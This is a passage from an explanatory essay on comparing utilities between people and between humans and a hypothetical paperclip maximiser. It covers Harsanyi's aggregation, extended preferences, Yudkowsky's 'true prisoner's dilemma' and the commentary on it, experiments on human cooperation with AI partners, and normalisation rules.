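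Peter Diamond objected to the condition on society's preferences in 1967. If two patients need the only dose of a medicine equally badly, and society is indifferent about which of them gets it, independence requires society to be indifferent between giving it to the first patient and tossing a coin. Diamond argued that the toss is better because it gives both patients a chance.

Utilities measured by gambles may also be the wrong things to add. Kenneth Arrow and Rawls both argued that they express attitudes to gambling, and that these attitudes have no moral significance. Harsanyi disagreed, but the cautious humanity illustrates the problem. Its third billion patients would count for a sixth as much as its first billion in society's sum, perhaps only because humanity dreads a gamble that might save nobody.

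### Being one person or another

Harsanyi's other argument is meant to supply the weights. He imagines a spectator who compares being one person with being another, each in their own situation. She must take on each person's tastes as well as their circumstances, so her own hatred of fish should not count against the life of someone who loves it. Philosophers call her rankings of such lives *extended preferences*.

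In an example from Greaves and Lederman, Makena prefers meat and Laurence prefers fish. Suppose that a spectator ranks being Makena with meat highest and being Laurence with meat lowest, and gives them utilities of 1 and 0. She finds being Makena with fish as good as a gamble with a 70% chance of the highest-ranked life and a 30% chance of the lowest, so its utility is 0.7. She finds being Laurence with fish as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of the highest and a 40% chance of the lowest, so its utility is 0.6. Makena therefore gains 0.3 from having meat instead of fish, and Laurence gains 0.6 from having fish instead of meat. If the kitchen can serve only one dish, it should serve fish. Because all four lives are prizes in the spectator's own gambles, she can measure both gains by the method that von Neumann and Morgenstern used for one person.

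Harsanyi thought that a single function, V, determines each person's utility from his circumstances and the psychological characteristics that explain his tastes. V is the same for everybody because it describes the laws of human psychology. He admitted that we know these laws badly and will often misjudge people whose background is very different from ours, but insisted that a judgement can be mistaken without being meaningless. He thought philosophers had greatly exaggerated the difficulty of comparing ordinary pleasures and misfortunes. The hard cases were rarer, such as deciding whether admirers of some esoteric abstract art really enjoy it enormously or are deceiving themselves.

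According to the Effective Altruism Forum's *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, Daniel Hausman objected that Harsanyi relied on the wrong kind of law. We can use psychology to explain roughly how an upbringing produces a taste for fish, but not to measure how much good the fish does on a scale that applies to everyone. A spectator needs a law that provides such a scale to compare people's welfare. If welfare means getting what one prefers, the spectator cannot find the scale in people's feelings, and deriving it from comparisons of their welfare would be circular.

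### Can the spectator do what Harsanyi asks?

Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, imagines Sue Dean, a woman born in 1980, trying to compare being Cleopatra with being Shakespeare. He doubts that she can consider these options. A person born in the first century BC would presumably not have been Sue, so Harsanyi seems to ask her to choose between two impossible options. She could consider only the parts of those lives that she might have led herself, but then she would have to leave out *Hamlet* and the throne of Egypt.

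Greaves and Lederman reply with a case from the philosopher David Lewis. A madman called Heimson believes that he is David Hume. He may know that Heimson is not Hume, so his delusion is the first-person belief "I am Hume". If he can believe this, someone else can wish to be Hume without thinking it possible, just as Makena can prefer to be cured when she knows that she will stay ill.

Adler had considered a reply like this. He argued that if Sue knows who she is, she can only treat the other lives as fiction, and people like things in fiction that they would hate in life. Sue might prefer the story of a drug addict who loses everything and is killed at fifty, just as she resolves to quit, to the story of a contented accountant who dies at eighty. Greaves and Lederman still seem right that Sue can have preferences about being other people, but the example shows that she can have them for reasons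 unconnected with how well the lives go.

Moral reasons cause the same problem. A spectator who believes in punishment might rather be a wrongdoer who goes to prison than one who escapes, even though the prisoner is worse off. Adler therefore asks the spectator to care about a person instead of imagining being that person. To compare two fates for Cleopatra, Sue asks whether, for Cleopatra's sake, she would rather Cleopatra died of a snakebite or spent her life in a Roman prison. This works well for comparing two fates of one person, but not for comparing Cleopatra with Shakespeare, because Sue cannot care only about Cleopatra and only about Shakespeare at the same time. In such cases Adler asks her to judge which of them is better off.

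Greaves and Lederman point out that this judgement is a belief, so Adler is no longer deriving the comparison from preferences alone. Sue can reasonably make the judgement, but she first needs some idea of what makes a life go well, which the spectator was supposed to provide.

### When spectators disagree

Two spectators might also rank the same lives differently. Harsanyi thought that they would agree if they had enough information, because a full description of a life would include the causes of the person's tastes. Greaves and Lederman answer with an example from the philosopher John Broome. Olga values intellectual achievement above money, and Neil has the opposite priorities. Olga would rather be an academic whose upbringing produced a love of learning than a banker whose upbringing produced a love of money. Neil would rather be the banker. Including the upbringings in the descriptions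 doesn't remove the effect of Olga's own upbringing on how she ranks the two lives. Broome (1998), in *Extended preferences*, concludes that preferences alone cannot support comparisons between people, and takes this to refute the view that all information about well-being comes from preferences.

Greaves and Lederman take the point further with an argument that their characters Neil and Olga can illustrate. Suppose Neil would make the better academic and Olga the richer banker. Each of them ranks four lives, and in each life the person living it keeps their present tastes.

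| | Best | Next | Next | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Olga's ranking** | Neil as academic | Olga as academic | Olga as banker | Neil as banker |
| **Neil's ranking** | Olga as banker | Neil as banker | Neil as academic | Olga as academic |

If well-being consists in getting what one prefers, Olga is better off as an academic than as a banker, and Neil is better off as a banker than as an academic. Both would rather be Olga as a banker than Neil as a banker, and both would rather be Neil as an academic than Olga as an academic. Suppose that everyone else agrees with these two comparisons. On this view of well-being, a unanimous preference can hardly be wrong about who is better off. The four comparisons then form a circle, which is impossible in a ranking, because Olga the academic is better off than Olga the banker, who is better off than Neil the banker, who is better off than Neil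 the academic, who is better off than Olga the academic.

Greaves and Lederman argue that every response to this problem has a serious drawback. The theorist could stop following people's preferences about their own lives, but that abandons the theory he set out to defend. Or he could count only the preferences of people who know the facts about well-being and never prefer a worse life to a better one. If two such people disagree about a pair of lives, neither life can be better than the other, and the lives cannot be equally good either. In a country of millions, someone will disagree about almost any pair, so hardly any comparisons between people would be left.

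The theorist's remaining option is to insist that perfectly rational and informed people would never disagree. This would be circular, because it would define rational preferences as those that match the facts about well-being, and those facts as whatever rational people prefer. It would be like defining rational people as those with true beliefs about arithmetic, then explaining that 1 + 1 = 2 because rational people believe it.

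A defender could reply that losing a few comparisons matters little. It may well be that neither Olga's life nor Neil's is better, and almost any spectator would agree that a malaria net does more for a child than five dollars do for the donor. This seems the most promising reply, but it requires overruling the occasional spectator who disagrees. The defender must then admit that rational, informed people can be wrong about which life is better, and this allows Olga and Neil to keep the preferences that caused the circle.

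Greaves and Lederman would rather do without the spectator. They suggest, among other things, treating the strength of a desire as a basic fact about a person's mind that others can compare with their own. We say, for example, that one child wants an extra scoop of ice cream more than another does. Nobody has worked this idea out in detail, and Robbins would have asked how anyone could check it.

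### One species, similar scales

Biology might provide a check on comparisons of utility between people. In 1995 the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested that natural selection had made people so alike that someone who imagines another person's feelings will usually get them about right. He admitted that firm evidence would be hard to find. In *Intraspecific economics*, Schulz (2025) finds a similar assumption behind Binmore's evolutionary account of why people sympathise with their families, friends and neighbours.

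Neither of them spelled the argument out, so Schulz does, starting with an analogy to the liver. Human livers all work in much the same way because a badly working liver is dangerous to anybody, so selection favours the same design, and because all humans inherit their livers from common ancestors. The capacity to want things also matters for survival, since it determines what people do, and humans inherit it too. People want different things, but the mechanism that produces those wants, including how intensely it responds, could be as uniform as the liver.

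Schulz thinks this argument fails as it stands. Even if people are broadly alike, the remaining differences might be large enough to matter. Most leaves on a sugar maple are between three and six inches across, so one normal leaf can be twice as wide as another. Natural selection can also favour several designs at once, as it seems to have done with haemoglobin, which Tibetan highlanders produce differently from other people. Above all, humans learn much of what they want from their culture, and they may also learn how intensely to want it. Children who grow up with stories about moderation may learn to want things less intensely than children who hear how Jacob tore his clothes in grief and refused all comfort.

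His revised argument uses this objection to support some comparisons. Stories that teach emotional restraint or abandon also teach useful things, such as when to plant crops, so a way of valuing things could spread with the farming advice even if it didn't itself benefit anyone. Schulz built a simulation in which ten founding families each start with a random farming method and a random utility scale, both numbered up to 100. The society's founding myth teaches the best of these methods, along with that family's scale. Families that farm better are more likely to have children, and the children copy their parents with small errors, then move closer to what the myth teaches.

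Everyone's scale ended up between 70 and 80 in one run and between 25 and 35 in another. More variation remained when listeners paid less attention to the myth's scale than to its farming advice. Schulz concludes that comparisons may often be possible within a culture and will be harder between cultures.

The simulation clarifies the mechanism but doesn't answer Robbins, because Schulz assigns a number to each family's scale before it starts. He therefore assumes that one family can value everything more intensely than another, and shows only how such differences might shrink. He also assumes that the scales make no difference to behaviour. A child who hears about Jacob might learn to grieve loudly without grieving more. Schulz accepts that people may learn only how to express their evaluations, but he thinks it plausible that they learn the intensity too, since they evidently learn what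 to want as well as how to act.

### The paperclip agent on three meanings of utility

Whether any of these methods could apply to the paperclip agent depends on what "utility" means, and Schulz distinguishes three meanings. Utility can measure felt pleasure. It can measure how highly someone values a thing, which differs from pleasure because a person may value speaking out against racism even though she finds it painful. Or it can only summarize choices.

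If utility is pleasure, the agent has no utility level at all, which is different from having a low one. A utilitarian would therefore count no gain to the agent from more paperclips, and a follower of maximin would not count it among the worst-off.

If utility is a summary of choices, the agent has a utility function but shares no scale with us. Robbins's difficulty in comparing the rich man and the poor man was a lack of evidence, since most people suspect that there is a fact about which man feels more, even if we can't observe it. On this reading, there is no such hidden fact about the agent. A complete record of everything it would choose would contain all there is to know about its utility, and would still not give us a common scale.

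Strength of preference is harder to judge. Suppose an engineer inspected the agent and found that it stores the number 5 for every paperclip. She could not conclude that it wants paperclips five times as much as an agent that stores the number 1, because either agent would act the same way if she changed its number. Researchers studying two people can at least look for the same process in two similar brains. The agent may have some feature that deserves to be called intensity, but nobody has said what it would be.

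Harsanyi's theorem still applies, because it requires only that the agent's choices satisfy the axioms, but it doesn't determine w. His spectator method fails because the spectator has to imagine being the agent, and it doesn't feel like anything to be an agent with three paperclips or with none. The laws of human psychology behind V don't cover the agent either. The spectator could still state a preference between being the agent with three paperclips and being a patient with a cure, but she would have no basis for it.

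Adler's sympathetic spectator might get a little further, because she could want the agent to have more paperclips for the agent's sake if she believed that getting what it wants is good for it. But she would still have to judge whether the agent with three paperclips is better off than a cured patient, and her sympathy wouldn't help her do that. The argument from similarity fails at its first premise, because the agent comes from another universe and shares neither our ancestors nor our stories.

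But suppose the spectator could somehow make the comparison. The payoff table gives humanity one column, but she might turn out to be any of four billion patients or the one agent, and Harsanyi gives her an equal chance of being each. Let a cure raise a patient's utility by 1 and a paperclip raise the agent's by g. Moving from DC to CC deprives a billion patients of cures and gives the agent two paperclips, so it raises average utility only if 2g is more than a billion. A paperclip would have to raise the agent's utility by more than 500 million cures raise the patients' utility in total. This is the earlier threshold of w = ½, restated in terms of how intense a single agent's satisfaction would have to be.

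### Preferences without feeling

Adding up preferences can also favour paperclips when maximisers greatly outnumber people. Anthony DiGiovanni gives the example of a world in which 99.99% of agents are unfeeling paperclip maximisers, which raises the question of whether such preferences belong in a moral sum at all. Take 10,000 agents, of whom 9,999 are maximisers and one is a woman with toothache. The last piece of steel can become either a dentist's tool or a paperclip. Suppose that we had a common scale and that each maximiser wanted the paperclip only a thousandth as much as the woman wanted relief. One paperclip would satisfy all the maximisers at once, so their combined preference would still outweigh hers by about ten to one.

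Most people will think that the woman should get her treatment. The simplest explanation is that only feelings count, so the 9,999 maximisers contribute nothing. Tomasik's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* (2006) describes this as one side of a classic debate among utilitarians. The other side holds that what matters is giving every organism what it wants, whatever that may be. Tomasik has strong intuitions on both sides and thinks he may lean towards satisfying idealised preferences. He also explores a compromise that gives more weight to the parts of a brain that produce pleasure and pain than to the parts that override them. An agent without parts that produce pleasure and pain would presumably get the smaller weight, or none.

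People who care about preferences have another way to exclude the paperclips, because they usually count only preferences about a person's own life. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with a fatal disease, wanting him to be cured, and never hearing of him again. If the stranger recovers, Parfit gets what he wanted, but his own life is no better. The maximisers do not care who has the paperclips so, as with Parfit, another paperclip seems to satisfy their preference without benefiting them.

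This may not work. The philosopher Tim Scanlon, whom Adler quotes, thought it odd to say that a distant star's chemical composition could make someone's life better just because it matched what he wanted. But Scanlon made an exception for an astronomer who has spent his life on a theory that the star would confirm. Adler likewise thinks that success in a long-standing goal can benefit a person who never feels happy about it and perhaps never learns of it. Making paperclips is clearly a paperclip maximiser's life's work, so anyone who denies that it benefits from succeeding probably has to argue from its lack of feeling.

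The best case for counting unfelt preferences involves creatures more like us. The philosopher David Chalmers imagines Vulcans, who see, think and pursue projects but never feel pleasure or displeasure. He thinks it would be wrong to kill one for a trivial reason, and many people agree. If they are right, pleasure and pain are not all that matters. But Vulcans are conscious, and Yudkowsky's agent may have no experiences, so a person could give weight to a Vulcan's projects and none to the agent's paperclips. A person could also think that we should leave a Vulcan alone but reject adding up Vulcans' aims, since the aims of enough Vulcans could then outweigh a toothache.

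If only feelings count, w is zero, and DC has the largest total in the paperclip game however strongly the agent's choices favour paperclips. Anyone who takes this view has to reject part of Harsanyi's case for positive weights, the condition that society prefers an outcome if somebody prefers it and nobody opposes it. When w is zero, society is indifferent between two outcomes whenever humanity is, even if the agent prefers one of them. Someone who thinks the agent's preferences count can keep the condition, but must still say how many lives a paperclip is worth.

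## The true prisoner's dilemma and the dispute over it, 2008 to 2024

Yudkowsky invented the paperclip game to improve how teachers introduce the prisoner's dilemma, not to ask what a paperclip is worth. In the story he criticized, the police hold two criminals who each face a year in prison. Testifying takes a year off a prisoner's own sentence and adds two years to his partner's. Each therefore serves one year if both stay silent and two if both testify. If only one testifies, he goes free and the other serves three years. Subtracting each of these sentences from three gives the numbers in the paperclip table.

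The teacher then asks the class to imagine that the prisoners don't care about each other. In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, Yudkowsky called this pretence fake because he thought people can't switch off their sympathy on request, just as a jury can't forget how events turned out. Most people would mind sending a partner to prison for three years, and some would rather serve a year alongside him than go free at his expense. For them, years in prison alone don't determine the payoffs, so the game is not a prisoner's dilemma. Readers find almost nothing to sympathise with in the paperclip agent, so they don't have to pretend not to care about it. Yudkowsky chose the stakes to make readers indignant at the thought of trading billions of lives for a couple of paperclips.

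The economist Robin Hanson replied in the comments that payoffs already include any concern for the other player. He wrote that almost every textbook gets this right but students mishear it anyway. Yudkowsky answered that this was exactly his complaint, because telling students that the numbers are utilities does little good while the story beside them is about money or prison. They disagreed only about how to teach the theory. Hanson accepted that the paperclips made the point clearer, but he would still begin an introductory course with the prisoners because beginners need the simplest possible example.

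In *Intuitions about utilities* (2021), a former pupil recalls a version of the prisoner's dilemma that a history class played for chocolate. Ten groups of three each drew a green or a pink card from an envelope. If every group drew green, each pupil got one chocolate. If the colours were mixed, pupils with pink got two each and pupils with green got none. After the first round, every group drew pink except the writer's, which kept drawing green until a teammate wrestled the envelope away and drew pink, and then nobody got anything. The writer later decided that altruism had little to do with drawing green, because the chocolate hardly mattered and looking virtuous in front of the class mattered a good deal. Once the other nine groups were drawing pink, the writer's group got no chocolate whichever card it drew, and its switch to pink deprived 27 classmates of two chocolates each.

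The same writer found that the paperclip version did not quite work either, because it is hard to imagine playing against something with wholly alien values and hard to feel the importance of billions of lives. They found it easier to grasp a choice between a sister and everyone else they had ever known.

### Caring about the other player

One commenter on Yudkowsky's post worked out what the material payoffs would have to be if the players did care about each other. Suppose each player's utility is

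U = aX + bY,

where X is the player's own material payoff, Y is the other player's, and a + b = 1. Yudkowsky's post opens with a standard table in which mutual cooperation is worth 3 to each player, mutual defection is worth 2 to each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the lone cooperator gets 0. Let the payoffs be in dollars. If the lone defector receives X and the cooperator receives Y, then

aX + bY = 5 and bX + aY = 0,

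so X = 5a/(a − b) and Y = −5b/(a − b).

| How much each player cares about itself | Lone defector receives | Lone cooperator receives |
|---|---|---|
| Cares only about itself | $5 | $0 |
| Three times as much as about the other | $7.50 | −$2.50 |
| Twice as much | $10 | −$5 |
| One and a half times as much | $15 | −$10 |
| Equally | Impossible | Impossible |

The more the players care about each other, the larger the sums needed to put them in conflict. When a = b, they have the same utility in every outcome, so the dilemma disappears because no sums of money could give one of them 5 and the other 0.

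With fixed material payoffs, the dilemma disappears sooner. In the prison story, testifying always takes one year off a prisoner's own sentence and adds two to his partner's. If he gives weight a to each of his own years and b to each of his partner's, he gains a and loses 2b by testifying. He therefore testifies only if a is more than 2b, and stays silent if he cares more than half as much about his partner as about himself.

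In the paperclip game, seizing substance S always saves a billion more human lives and deprives the agent of two paperclips, so humanity again prefers to seize it when a is more than 2b. But X and Y are now different goods, and b/a is the number of lives, in billions, that humanity would give up for one paperclip. Humanity escapes the dilemma only if it would give up more than 500 million. Yudkowsky's example works because no reader values paperclips that highly. This threshold is the same as w = ½, but it describes humanity's own preferences, so nobody has to compare humanity's utility with the agent's. The case a = b also loses its special meaning, because whether humanity "cares equally" about lives and paperclips depends on whether one counts lives singly or in billions.

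Yudkowsky thought that people often prefer mutual cooperation to defecting alone, but prefer mutual defection to being the only one who cooperates. A weighted sum can't represent both preferences in the prison story, because whatever the values of a and b, a prisoner who prefers silence when his partner is silent also prefers it when his partner testifies. Guilt can produce both. Suppose each prisoner would feel as bad about betraying a silent partner as about serving eighteen months. He then prefers a year in prison with his partner to going free alone, but if he expects his partner to testify, he testifies too and serves two years instead of three. Mutual silence and mutual testimony are then both equilibria, which makes the game a stag hunt.

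### People playing against machines

Experimenters can test whether people treat an unfeeling partner differently, at least for small sums. In *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Karpus, Krüger and colleagues had 201 people play a prisoner's dilemma once, with either an anonymous person or an AI system. Players earned 70 points each if both cooperated and 30 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 100 and the cooperator nothing. Each point was worth two cents. The researchers told the players that the system was being developed to reason much as humans do, and made it cooperate as often as people had.

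Of those who played with a person, 49% cooperated, compared with 36% of those who played with the AI. The difference in expectations was smaller and could be chance, as about 59% expected a person to cooperate and 52% expected the AI to. Among players who expected cooperation, 71% of those playing with a person cooperated, compared with 54% of those playing with the AI.

The gap was wider in a game of trust. The first player could end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player could give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. The equal split was chosen by 75% of second players when the first player was a person and by 34% when it was the AI.

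The model with a and b predicts that a player in either of these two games should cooperate if she counts her partner's points at more than three sevenths of her own. Cooperation rates should therefore be similar in both games, but with human partners they were 49% and 75%. Knowing that someone has already trusted you seems to add a further reason to cooperate, perhaps guilt or gratitude. With the AI the rates were 36% and 34%, so its trust seems to have added no such reason. This comparison is suggestive at best, because different people played the two games.

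People might also have defected because they wanted to beat the machine. Karpus and colleagues tested this with a stag hunt, in which a player who defected against a cooperative partner finished ahead of the partner but earned 50 points less than by cooperating. The cooperation rate was 86% with people and 80% with the AI, not a significant difference. The players seem to have exploited the machine mainly when doing so earned them more points. *The art of compensation* summarises a review of more than 90 experiments with computerised players, which likewise found that people were more selfish when some of the other players were artificial.

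This may depend on where people live. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 600 people in Japan played the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, and compares them with the earlier American players. In the prisoner's dilemma, 41% of the Japanese players cooperated with people and 42% with the AI. In the trust game, 66% of second players rewarded a person and 56% rewarded the AI, a gap that could be due to chance. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it observed, so Japanese players may still exploit machines a little. There is reasonably good evidence that they do so less than Americans in the trust game, but only weak evidence in the prisoner's dilemma.

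The researchers also asked players how guilty they felt, on a scale from 0 to 6. Japanese players who had exploited a cooperative AI averaged 2.5. Americans averaged 0.7 after exploiting the AI and 1.5 after exploiting a person. An earlier survey found that people in Japan are more likely than Americans to believe robots can feel emotions. The researchers speculate that this might explain the difference.

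The American results partly support Yudkowsky, since fewer people cooperated when their partner was a machine. But more than a third still did, although the machine's points benefited nobody and the researchers never suggested otherwise. Perhaps some people care about a partner whether or not it has feelings, or perhaps sixty cents was too little to make them drop a habit of cooperating. Under either explanation, we can't tell what they would do with a billion lives at stake.

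### One "utilon" each

Seven years after the post appeared, a commenter counted a billion lives as one unit of utility, or "utilon", for humanity and a paperclip as one utilon for the agent. He argued that the paperclip game is therefore just the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, and that both sides should cooperate (CC).

These units are adequate for ranking outcomes, though they misdescribe the cautious humanity's attitude to gambles. They give no basis for comparing utilities between the players, just as calling a dollar and a yen one unit of money each doesn't show that they buy the same amount.

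The commenter's argument didn't need the comparison, because it used only the fact that each side's ranking mirrors the other's. Another reader relied on the comparison when he wrote that an impartial observer would choose CC and would simply value a billion lives the same as one paperclip. A later reply called this observer "an incredibly partial Cooperation Fetishist" and predicted contradictions as soon as one player faced two dilemmas at once.

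Suppose that humanity and the agent play a second game with the same numbers of lives but a thousand times as many paperclips. With lives counted in billions, CC is (2, 2,000), CD is (0, 3,000), DC is (3, 0) and DD is (1, 1,000). An observer who adds lives and paperclips at a fixed rate picks CC in the original game only if a paperclip counts for between 500 million and 2 billion lives. In the second game, she picks CC only if it counts for between 500,000 and 2 million. No rate falls in both ranges, so an observer who favours mutual cooperation in every such game must have some other reason. She might be following Nash's bargaining rule, which selects CC in both games without comparing the players' utilities.

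### Whether the two choices are linked

One such reason is that the two sides' choices may be linked. Let p be the probability that the agent makes the same move as humanity, whichever move humanity makes. If humanity cooperates, it saves 2p billion people on average. If it defects, it saves

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3 = 3 − 2p

billion. Cooperating does better when p is above 3/4. For the cautious humanity, the threshold is 10/13, or about 77%. No paperclips appear in either calculation. The agent could have a million times as much at stake, or want staples, and humanity's threshold would be the same.

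Readers disagreed about whether humanity may reason in this way. Allan Crossman argued that it may not, because its move cannot influence the paperclip maximiser's, and defecting saves an extra billion people whatever the maximiser does. Another reader, Simpleton, replied that the link need not be causal. If a computer finds that 2^3021377 − 1 is prime, it can conclude that an identical computer a light year away will get the same answer, even though neither affects the other. Similarly, two agents that apply the same reasoning to the same problem will make the same choice, so only CC and DD are possible, and both agents prefer CC. Crossman came to think this was probably right for agents who could verify that they reasoned identically, but he saw nothing in Yudkowsky's story to suggest that humanity and the paperclip maximiser could do this.

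Another reader pointed to Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*, which defends cooperation on similar grounds. If defecting is the right choice for you, it is also right for the other party. You cannot cause the other party to cooperate, but your cooperating can entail that it does.

The commenter with the utilons tried to derive the link from rationality alone. He argued that two rational agents with mirrored preferences must make the same move, which rules out CD and DC and leaves CC as the better of the remaining two. One reader replied that an agent that defects while humanity cooperates gets its favourite outcome, so it is hard to call it irrational. Another objected that the argument assumes rational agents can reach CC, which is what it set out to prove. A third asked how surprised he would be if he told himself that the maximiser was a rational agent like him, cooperated, and then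 saw it defect. He said he would not be very surprised, which is hard to reconcile with the calculation above, since he needs to be at least 75% confident of a match.

Yudkowsky remarked only that he had not said he would defect. His later timeless decision theory recommends cooperation when each side knows that the other also uses the theory. An agent that cares only about paperclips could meet this requirement, because it concerns how the agent makes decisions.

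### When one side has far more at stake

Linked reasoning is easiest to apply when both players face the same problem. In 2010 a LessWrong contributor described a variant in which they do not. A powerful and malicious being abducts you and makes you play against a paperclip maximiser from another universe. Each of you knows something about how the other makes decisions. The outcomes are all losses:

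| First game | Maximiser: C | Maximiser: D |
|---|---|---|
| **You: C** | You lose 2 billion lives and are miserable; it loses 2 paperclips | You lose 5 billion lives and suffer severe torture; it loses nothing |
| **You: D** | You lose nothing; it loses 8 paperclips | You lose 3 billion lives and suffer torture; it loses 4 paperclips |

Without telling you, the being has also abducted another human and another maximiser from the same universe as the first. They play for different stakes, which include small random changes to the maximiser's utility function:

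| Second game | Maximiser: C | Maximiser: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Human: C** | Human loses 2 cents; it loses 100 paperclips and undergoes 1 change | Human loses 8 cents; it loses nothing |
| **Human: D** | Human loses nothing; it loses 400 paperclips and undergoes 4 changes | Human loses 4 cents; it loses 200 paperclips and undergoes 2 changes |

Both games are prisoner's dilemmas. If all four players cooperate, the humans lose two billion lives and two cents, and the maximisers lose 102 paperclips and undergo one change. If instead the side with less at stake in each game cooperates and lets the other side defect, the humans lose eight cents in total and the maximisers lose eight paperclips. Both do far better than they would by cooperating in both games.

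The contributor suspected that agents who took relative stakes into account could beat agents who always cooperated with their equals, but did not know how. One commenter thought people already take relative stakes into account. If he stood to win or lose ten cents while a stranger stood to die or gain ten billion dollars, he would let the stranger win, and he would expect the stranger to do the same for him.

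Another commenter objected that you know only your own game, and that you cannot define relative value from a single trade. This is a serious problem for the proposal as it stands, because identifying "the side with less at stake" requires comparing your lives with the maximiser's paperclips, and neither table gives a rate of exchange between them.

Others replied that each player could choose a policy before learning which side it would be on. A maximiser would then compare its own losses in a game that is small for it with its own losses in one that is large. Yielding in the first game costs it eight paperclips instead of two, and having the human yield in the second saves it a hundred. If s is the chance of landing in the second game, and we ignore the changes to its utility function, the policy beats universal cooperation when

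100s > 6(1 − s),

which means when s is above about 5.7%. A human who adopts the policy risks six extra cents to avoid losing two billion lives, so for humans almost any chance of being in the first game is enough. Nobody has to say how many lives a paperclip is worth.

A sceptic asked what evidence anyone had that other games existed, or that their stakes balanced out. He wrote that some entity might torture an innocent person every time he eats a banana, but without evidence of this he will go on eating bananas. A defender of the policy answered that there was no evidence of an imbalance in one's own favour either, and that a player should prepare for every kind of game. It helps the defender a little that the games need not balance, since the maximiser needs only about a 6% chance of being on the other side. But the maximiser needs a reason to believe in that 6%, and in a single encounter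 with strangers it may have none.

The policy also fails if only one side follows it. A maximiser that yields to humans who would never yield to it gives away paperclips for nothing in return, so this kind of cooperation depends on linked choices too. The players must also be able to tell who should yield. In these two games, each player can see whether the stakes are large or small by its own standards. If both sides found the stakes large, they would need a rule for putting their utilities on one scale.

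### Values that decide how to play

The policy of yielding is part of how a player decides, not part of its table of losses. *Conceptual problems with utility functions*, an essay from 2018, turns this into a general objection. Its main example is the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide some money and another accepts or refuses, with both getting nothing after a refusal. Many divisions are efficient, and real people choose among them by their sense of fairness. But fairness is one of their values, and the utility function was supposed to include all of their values. Either it does, and the payoffs are not just amounts of money, or the players are using values that the table leaves out. The essayist concludes that no true prisoner's dilemma exists, because calling something a dilemma asks people to resolve it with their own values, which the payoffs were supposed to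 include already.

The first reply was that the utility function can include fairness. This works in many cases. Suppose one person offers a woman a share of $10, which she can accept or refuse. She gains one unit of utility for each dollar she receives and loses one for each dollar by which her share falls short of the other person's. An offer of $3 leaves a gap of $4 and is worth −1 to her, so she refuses it and gets 0. An offer of $4 leaves a gap of $2 and is worth 2, so she accepts. Her refusal of $3 looks irrational only to someone who mistakes dollars for her payoffs, which is like mistaking years in prison for the prisoners' payoffs in the prison story.

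But even with a complete table, a player may still not know what to do. In one variant of the paperclip game, all of substance S is destroyed if both players seize it. Humanity can't work out from the table whether to play for the equilibrium in which only humanity seizes S or the one in which only the agent does. The essayist thinks agents escape such deadlocks by drawing on a further layer of values, and then another if they need it. When a commenter suggested that this endless stack of layers might be the problem, the essayist replied that it was the solution, since agents have to do something.

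The objection seems right that a utility function does not always determine a move, but the missing factor may not be a value. Another commenter pointed out that the result also depends on how well the players can model each other, which people do not usually count among their values. If humanity can predict that the agent will seize S, humanity should hold back, whatever it thinks about fairness. Similarly, British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to, and few of them care about the left for its own sake.

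The objection is weakest against the prisoner's dilemma itself, which has only one equilibrium. The essayist thought that symmetry and hope, both human values, still inclined Yudkowsky towards cooperating, and suspected that he had started with that conclusion and then looked for an argument. Commenters replied that they had not seen him call cooperation the right answer in general, and that his claim was about agents who know that they reason alike. Such an agent can cooperate without placing any extra value on symmetry, because it believes the two decisions are connected and so expects, under the payoffs already in the table, to save two billion people instead of one billion.

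### Restraint towards the agent

Some values concern what one player may do to another. Yudkowsky set them aside when he wrote that humanity prefers DC to CC "leaving aside the actions that produced it". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took them up in *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), whose title uses a common nickname for the paperclip maximiser. He worries that examples like the true prisoner's dilemma cast the maximiser so firmly as an adversary that readers forget its preferences might deserve some weight. He argues that humans should not kill or enslave agents merely for wanting different things, and should help them on their own terms when doing so requires little sacrifice. He does not go as far as adding up everyone's preferences, because he thinks that approach fails when sadists and paperclip maximisers are included.

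Carlsmith's main example is a group of law-abiding, kindly people who spend their money on paperclips and store them in boxes in their garages. Most of us would leave them alone, as we do stamp collectors. He then imagines that they grow rich by honest trade until most of the future's resources are going to become paperclips, while everyone else keeps a secure and ample home. He would consider this "a catastrophic waste of potential", but he insists that it differs from a maximiser killing everyone and taking what they own. People may use force against an attacker that they may not use against a successful competitor with odd tastes.

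Carlsmith is inclined to extend this tolerance even to agents that feel nothing. He doubts that our present concept of consciousness is clear enough to matter so much morally. He also imagines aliens who dismiss human beings because our minds lack some mechanism that theirs have, and asks how we would like that. Rules about respecting boundaries also developed partly so that agents with different aims could live together, which does not require the agents to have feelings. Someone could accept this last reason and still hold that only feelings count when adding up benefits. She would then set w at zero but still think it wrong to take the agent's property.

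He also sees practical advantages in tolerance, since it avoids the losses of conflict, especially when the parties have roughly equal power. He admits that tolerance is not enough for a good future. Agents could all respect one another's property in a world without love or joy, so somebody has to want those things and have the power to keep them.

Carlsmith does not say how to play the paperclip game, and his principles support different answers. If each side had a rightful claim to half of substance S, seizing more would be theft, but if nobody owned it, seizing it would be closer to racing another country for empty land, which he judges less harshly. He also accepts that preventing great harm can justify crossing a boundary, and a billion more people would die if S were left to the agent, whatever the agent does.

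An outcome includes the players' moves, so humanity can count its own seizure of S as bad and lower its payoffs for DC and DD. This would change its move only if it thought the seizure was worse than letting a billion people die, and hardly anyone would think so. But if S cured only headaches, and the extra share would spare one person a single headache, even a slight reluctance to take what the agent wanted would make humanity cooperate.

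## Putting utility functions on one scale, 1995 to 2025

Under Harsanyi's theorem, an arbiter should add up the players' utilities, but she still has to choose the weights. She could do this by *normalisation*, which uses a rule to fix the zero and the unit of each utility function before she adds them. The rules in this section use only simple statistics, such as the gap between an agent's best option and its worst, so the arbiter doesn't have to imagine being a paperclip maximiser or decide whether it has feelings.

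Suppose she has a list of options. For each agent, let M be the highest utility it would get from any option, m the lowest, and μ the average over all options.

| Rule | Normalised utility of option x |
|---|---|
| Max-min (or zero-to-one) | [u(x) − m] / (M − m) |
| Max-mean | [u(x) − μ] / (M − μ) |
| Mean-min | [u(x) − m] / (μ − m) |
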